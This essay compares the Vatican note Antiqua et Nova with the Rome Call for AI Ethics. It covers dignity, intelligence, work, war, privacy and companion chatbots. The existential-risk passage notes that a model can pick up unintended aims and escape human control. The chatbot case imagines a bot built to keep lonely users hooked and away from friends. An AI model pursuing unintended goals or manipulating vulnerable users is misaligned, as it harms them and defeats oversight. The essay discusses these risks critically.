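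On transparency, both texts leave room for systems that nobody fully understands. The Call does so with the words "in principle", and Antiqua et Nova accepts that AI sometimes follows paths "that humans cannot reconstruct" (45). But the note has no equivalent of the Call's duty of explanation. A rejected borrower could appeal to the Call for information about the logic behind the decision, but would find only a general demand for transparent algorithms in the note. Word on Fire overstates the role of transparency in the note by calling it a "crucial theme". The term appears in only four paragraphs, and in two of them (62 and 84) it concerns honesty about the use of AI.

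*Antiqua et Nova* addresses **inclusion** mostly through warnings. AI could help organisations find people in need, but it could also create new forms of poverty and worsen existing inequalities (51–52). The most specific example is medicine. As healthcare turns towards prevention and lifestyle, AI tools may favour people who already have good food and good doctors, giving the wealthy personalised health advice while others struggle to see a doctor at all (76). The document asks for "equitable frameworks" to prevent this. The Call, by contrast, gives developers a general duty to consider the needs of all human beings.

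Antiqua et Nova is more precise than the Rome Call about what bias means. Footnote 93 defines it as systematic errors that may disadvantage certain groups in unintended ways, or as the result of training on a biased data set. Such errors matter in healthcare, according to paragraph 75, because a mistake in one widely used system multiplies and individual injustices add up to social inequality.

On social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour, characteristics or history, paragraph 94 of Antiqua et Nova quotes Francis's Minerva speech, in which he said that past behaviour should not deny a person the chance to change. He gave the G7 the example of programs that help judges decide on home confinement by predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. An unpaid parking fine from years before can influence the result. If such a program made equally few errors for every ethnic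 group, it could pass a test of impartiality under the Call. Francis's objection would still apply, because he thought people can surprise us in ways that a machine cannot take into account.

**Reliability** also has two meanings in Antiqua et Nova. Robustness, in paragraph 46, is close to the Rome Call's demand that systems work reliably. In paragraph 86, which is about "hallucination", when a generative system produces false content that looks real, Antiqua et Nova asks everyone who makes or uses AI to be committed to truthfulness and accuracy. A chatbot can run without faults and still invent a court case, so a company could meet the first demand but not the second.

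*Antiqua et Nova* protects **privacy** more broadly than the Call, which covers only "users". It describes privacy as a boundary around a person's inner life and connects it with religious freedom, since a government can use surveillance to control believers (90). It rejects surveillance that exploits people, restricts their freedom or benefits a few at the expense of the many (93). This would also protect passers-by scanned by facial recognition cameras. The note barely mentions security (46), while the Call also asks for "robust digital security measures".

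### Disclosure, regulation, education and work

Both texts respond to the risk that people will mistake a machine for a person. Under the Rome Call, everyone must be aware when they are interacting with a machine. Antiqua et Nova observes that people can no longer take this awareness for granted (59), and concludes that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person. Doing so for fraud is "a grave ethical violation" (62). The two rules would usually give the same answer, but they could differ over a telephone agent that has a human name and voice but never claims to be human. If the caller does not realise it is a machine, the company has failed to meet the Call's standard, but it has broken the rule in Antiqua et Nova only if its silence counts as misrepresentation.

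The dicasteries also blame practitioners' language for blurring the line between human and machine (59). In footnote 7, they explain that their own descriptions of what AI does are figurative.

Antiqua et Nova is firmer on regulation than the Rome Call. It calls for regulation that keeps companies accountable for AI "and all its consequences" (46), careful regulation of AI-generated misinformation (88), and regulators who watch for excessive surveillance (93). The last of these overlaps with the Rome Call's concern about facial recognition. Neither document sets out what a law should contain or which body should enforce it.

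Education is a major subject in both texts, and they agree most about teaching people to understand AI. Both say schools should teach the social and ethical side of AI, and paragraph 82 of Antiqua et Nova quotes a message in which Francis asks the same of universities and scientific societies. Both also reject an education that consists only of skills, and Antiqua et Nova says education should form the whole person (77–78).

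The two documents agree less about using AI to teach. The Call mainly presents technology as a means of access and support. Antiqua et Nova also recognizes the value of tailored help and quick feedback, particularly where teachers are scarce (80), but warns that students may come to depend on systems that hand them answers (81–82). It stresses that a teacher's physical presence creates a relationship that AI cannot replicate (79).

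The wording on work is unusually similar. The Rome Call's introduction envisages human beings "supported rather than gradually replaced" by technology, and Antiqua et Nova says AI "should assist, not replace, human judgment" (70). But the Call has no section on labour, and its sentence concerns human beings in general. Antiqua et Nova has five paragraphs on work (66–70), which describe how AI can replace workers or make their jobs worse. Employers can make workers keep pace with machines, monitor them automatically and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks (67), even without cutting any jobs. Where AI does eliminate jobs, a few people may gain while many become poorer (68).

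### What other AI charters have in common with them

Much of this agreement is common to AI ethics documents of the period, and comparing the note with almost any other charter would probably produce a similar table. A survey for the Council of Europe (2020), published in the same year as the Call, examined 116 AI ethics documents. It found growing agreement on transparency, justice, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy, although no principle was common to all 116. Transparency, responsibility and privacy are also principles in the Call. Its other principles overlap with the rest of the list, since inclusion and impartiality are forms of justice, and security and reliability help to prevent harm.

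The Call's first corporate signatories already had such lists. IBM describes all six of the Call's principles as part of its own Principles for Trust and Transparency. Fortune (2020) reported at the signing that IBM and Microsoft also belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry organisation with another set of ethical principles. The overlap between the Call and the note is therefore weak evidence that the dicasteries worked from the Call. It is also weak evidence that the two texts would lead to the same decisions, since the surveyed charters shared generic principles but "sharply disagree over the details" of practice.

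The survey found much less attention to sustainability, dignity and solidarity, and here the two Roman texts stand out. Both make human dignity a standard for the whole technology. Both also treat care for the planet as part of AI ethics and call the earth our "common home", a phrase from the title of Francis's 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*. The most distinctive ideas the two documents share were already in Francis's teaching before either was written. The note cites *Laudato Si'* repeatedly, so it did not need the Call as a source for this concern with the planet.

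## Where does Antiqua et Nova differ from the Rome Call?

The Rome Call is a pledge and *Antiqua et Nova* is Church teaching, and most of the other differences between them follow from that. The Call has authority only over those who accept it, who can be companies, governments or religious leaders of any faith. The note's authority comes from the two Vatican dicasteries that issued it with the pope's approval, and it is not open for signature. The Academy needed wording for the Call that companies such as IBM and leaders of other faiths could accept. The dicasteries wrote mainly for believers, so they could discuss the soul, the purpose of human life and the worship of false gods.

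The Call and the note each reach people the other misses. Cisco's directors, who accepted the Call, may see no reason to obey a doctrinal note. But the Call has much less to offer a mother wondering whether her son should talk to a chatbot every evening. The Vatican wrote the note primarily for parents and teachers. Under the principle of subsidiarity, paragraph 110 gives individual users, families, companies, governments and international organisations a share in directing AI, so the mother need not wait for a regulator to act or for the chatbot's maker to sign a pledge.

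### Two grounds for human dignity

The Call takes its idea of dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does not explain why people have it. Signatories can therefore bring their own reasons, which suits a pledge of this kind. But if they disagree about a new case, such as whether a robot carer offends the dignity of a man with dementia, the Call has no deeper account of dignity to help them decide.

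Unlike the Rome Call, Antiqua et Nova gives a reason for human dignity, which is that people are made in the image of God. It therefore concludes that an unconscious person has as much dignity as anyone else (34). This matters for AI because, if human worth came from ability, every advance in the technology would threaten it.

Antiqua et Nova grounds human dignity in creation in the image of God, a premise that a reader who does not believe in God has no reason to accept. Paragraph 34 also includes the unborn child among those whose dignity remains intact, which many people who support the Rome Call would dispute. The Call follows the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that people are *born* equal, and neither document addresses dignity before birth.

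Antiqua et Nova accepts human rights and holds that human dignity underpins them. These rights include the newer "neuro-rights", which protect a person's brain and mental privacy. A Catholic can therefore accept the Call's grounds and add a further one beneath them, whereas an atheist cannot accept the note's religious grounds.

### Intelligence and moral agency

The Rome Call has only half a sentence on the nature of machines, which says without argument that technologies may behave like rational actors but are "in no way human". Antiqua et Nova argues the point at length, starting with what the word "intelligence" means.

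The computer scientist John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human (7). Similarly, a machine passes Alan Turing's test if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's (11). Both definitions depend only on what the machine produces. The dicasteries call this a functional idea of intelligence, and they object to the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing when applied to a person (10).

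Antiqua et Nova describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person. It takes from Thomas Aquinas a distinction between intellect, which grasps a truth directly, and reason, which works towards it by argument (14). People use both through a body and in relationships, and they want the truth even when it is of no use to them (16–23). The document's examples include an artisan who can see a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say (27).

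AI, by contrast, learns from data, including records of other people's experiences, rather than from experiences of its own (31). Paragraph 33 gives an illness, an embrace of reconciliation and a sunset as examples of experiences that can teach a person something no device working only with data could learn. Antiqua et Nova concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think (12), and that it is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (35).

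Antiqua et Nova argues in paragraph 39 that humans, unlike machines, can be moral agents, who decide freely, listen to conscience and accept the consequences of their decisions. Its rules about responsibility rest on this claim.

Many philosophers would reject this account of the mind. A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is defined by what it does, would reply that the dicasteries have defined intelligence so that no machine could ever qualify. To a functionalist, a system that plans, reasons and corrects its own mistakes is thinking. The dicasteries nearly concede that no level of performance could change their view. In footnote 10, they say that even a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, "would still remain functional in nature". Their position is therefore hard for advances in AI to refute, but it is also a poor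 guide to what AI will be able to do.

That footnote matters because paragraph 8 is out of date. It describes current systems as "narrow AI", typically designed for limited functions such as translating languages or predicting the path of a storm. A single general-purpose agent can now translate, write software, analyse images and carry out long projects with little help. The dicasteries also apply their main argument to AGI, so it does not depend on the "narrow AI" label.

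Some of the supporting claims are easier to challenge. Antiqua et Nova's statement that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (32) applies only to the AI of its time. Paragraph 31 relies partly on AI's lack of a physical body, but engineers can connect a model to a robot with cameras and touch sensors. The dicasteries could answer that a robot's sensors are not a living body united with a soul. That answer fits their theology but will not persuade anyone who doubts that the soul exists.

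The argument about dignity is safer because it does not depend on any limit to what AI can do. According to paragraph 34 of Antiqua et Nova, a translator keeps all of her worth even when a machine does her work better and she loses her advantage in the labour market.

### Power, medicine, resources and war

The Call's six principles mostly apply to one system at a time. A company could follow them in every product it sells and still acquire too much power over what people read, buy and believe. Antiqua et Nova treats this concentration of power as a separate ethical problem (53), because such companies could manipulate consciences and the democratic process. Nobody can fully oversee the vast data sets involved, which makes abuse harder to trace.

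Antiqua et Nova also warns that the large AI companies may keep most of the value that AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it (64). Handing finance over entirely to digital systems could also erode the variety of local institutions that helps an economy in a crisis (65). The dicasteries do not say whether they want competition law, public ownership or something else, so this part of the note describes the problems better than it explains how to solve them.

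Antiqua et Nova sets a firm limit in medicine that the Rome Call lacks. It says that decisions about a patient's treatment must remain with a human being and "should never be delegated to AI" (74). Under the Call, a hospital could let software choose between two drugs if the system were explainable, reliable and unbiased and someone were responsible for the result. The note would require a doctor to make the choice. This rule could harm patients if the software made fewer mistakes than the doctor, a possibility that the paragraph does not address.

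Only Antiqua et Nova discusses the resources that AI itself consumes. It points out that words such as "the cloud" hide the machines, cables, energy and water behind the technology, and that larger models need more computing power (96). It asks for sustainable solutions but doesn't set a limit or require companies to publish their consumption. It also doubts that efficiency will be enough, and quotes Francis's call to seek solutions "not only in technology but in a change of humanity" (97).

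The difference is clearest in war. A drone that selects its own targets could in theory be secure, reliable and free of bias, with a named commander answerable for it, as the Call's principles require. Antiqua et Nova would still object, because the drone has no capacity for moral judgement (100). It repeats Francis's call for a ban. It also objects that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which works against the principle that force should be a last resort, and that they could set off an arms race (99). It leaves room for some military uses of AI, however, asking for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" of AI in armaments (103).

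After discussing weapons, Antiqua et Nova turns to existential risk, the danger that AI could threaten humanity's survival. It says this risk "demands serious attention" (101), but considers malicious people misusing AI the more immediate concern (102). This ranking is hard to reconcile with paragraph 45, which warns that people may lose some control over AI models as the models become better at learning independently. The same paragraph is too confident in saying that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. Developers shape a modern model's behaviour through training, and the model can pick up aims that nobody intended. Such a system could do great harm without being a moral agent or being able to think in the document's sense.

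### Empathy, companionship and idolatry

Antiqua et Nova goes well beyond the Rome Call's disclosure rule in its treatment of relationships. It holds that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy (61), because empathy means recognising another person as unique and understanding even their silences, and because emotions involve the body. An AI that answers a prompt with the right phrase is only simulating empathy. The note raises a special concern about children, who may get used to chatbots and start to treat people in the same transactional way, for example by seeing a teacher as a dispenser of information (60).

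The last specific subject is religion. Some people turn to AI for meaning, and the dicasteries warn that treating it as a greater being with which to share one's life would make it a substitute for God (104–105). They say AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI at least seems to speak. They add that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, because human beings made it and supplied the material that trained it.

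No engineering standard follows from Antiqua et Nova's warning against idolising AI. Developers can test a model for bias, but they have no such test for whether its users idolise it, although they could stop marketing it as all-knowing. The warning is mainly for users and their pastors. The Rome Call could hardly have included it, because the pledge is open to people of every religion and none.

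### A companion chatbot under both texts

Suppose that a company sells a chatbot to lonely adults as a friend to talk to. It could meet the Call's six principles as follows:

| Principle | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains in plain language how the chatbot forms its replies and what it remembers |
| Inclusion | Offers it in many languages and adapts it for blind and deaf users |
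| Responsibility | Names an executive who answers for any harm |
| Impartiality | Tests whether it treats users of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups equally well |
| Reliability | Checks that it behaves consistently, including when a user is in distress |
| Security and privacy | Encrypts conversations and never sells them |

The chatbot also states at the start of every conversation that it is a machine, which satisfies the Call's separate rule on disclosure.

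The Call's ban on exploiting people, especially the most vulnerable, could still apply to the company. If the company earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot, it has a reason to make the chatbot plead with users not to leave, or to let it discourage them from seeing friends. Doing this to lonely people would be exploitation on any reasonable reading, even with full disclosure. The Call also says AI should help people develop their abilities, and a product that deepens dependence does not do that.

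But the company could remove these features. It could charge a flat monthly fee, end conversations politely after an hour and encourage users to call a relative. The Call would then offer little basis for objecting, since adults would be choosing an honest product that treats them fairly.

The dicasteries would object to the chatbot's purpose. A label does not make simulated affection real, and Antiqua et Nova warns in paragraph 63 that replacing relationships with God and other people risks putting "a lifeless image" in their place. The objection depends on AI replacing those relationships, since the same paragraph welcomes AI that helps people to connect with one another. A widower who uses the chatbot to practise a difficult conversation with his estranged daughter would be using it well. If he stopped answering her calls because the chatbot was easier company, he would be doing what the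 dicasteries fear, though the software might be the same.

The hardest case for the note is a housebound woman with nobody to visit her. The chatbot replaces no relationship in her life, and without it she would have no conversation. Paragraph 63 calls on people to console those in sorrow, which suggests that her neighbours and parish should visit her. This is a good answer to what she is owed, but it helps her little on an evening when nobody comes. The paragraph also offers no evidence on whether companion chatbots make people more or less lonely over time. Such evidence would help show how often these products displace human company, though it could not settle whether simulated friendship is good for a person.

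### The dispute over ethical codes

The chatbot is an example of a wider disagreement about whether ethical codes are enough. In September 2025, Leo XIV said that a purely ethical approach to AI is not enough, because ethics needs an account of what a human being is. In May 2026, Bishop Antonio Staglianò, an Italian theologian, also questioned whether ethical codes in general are enough, though he was not speaking of the Rome Call. Archbishop Pegoraro has defended the Call by saying that the current debate confirms it.

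New arguments about deepfakes, bias and accountability suggest that the Call picked lasting problems in 2020. But a list can name the right problems and still give too little guidance on products such as companion chatbots, where people disagree about what is good for a person. A better defense of the Call is that companies and religions with different views of human nature need shared rules now, and would have none if they waited to agree on what a human being is.

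Leo's criticism in September 2025 concerned the foundations of ethical codes, while his remark in October 2026 that the world needs institutions to put known principles into practice concerned their enforcement. *Antiqua et Nova* supplies a foundation, but like the Call it has no means of making a company comply.

Leo XIV's own major text on AI, the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, continues the note's approach in form and subject. It is papal teaching rather than a pledge, and its stated theme is safeguarding the human person. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, and it was published ten days later. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and capital, which began modern Catholic social teaching. The date presents AI, like the industrial economy, as a question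 for the whole of that teaching.

*A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on Leo XIV's encyclical, says that *Antiqua et Nova* laid the ethical groundwork and that the encyclical differs mainly in its scope and authority. The higher authority gives the Church's teaching on AI more weight among Catholics, but technology companies are no more obliged to follow an encyclical than a note like *Antiqua et Nova*.

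The institutions behind the two documents now work together on the Vatican's new commission on AI, which includes both the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Dicastery for Culture and Education.
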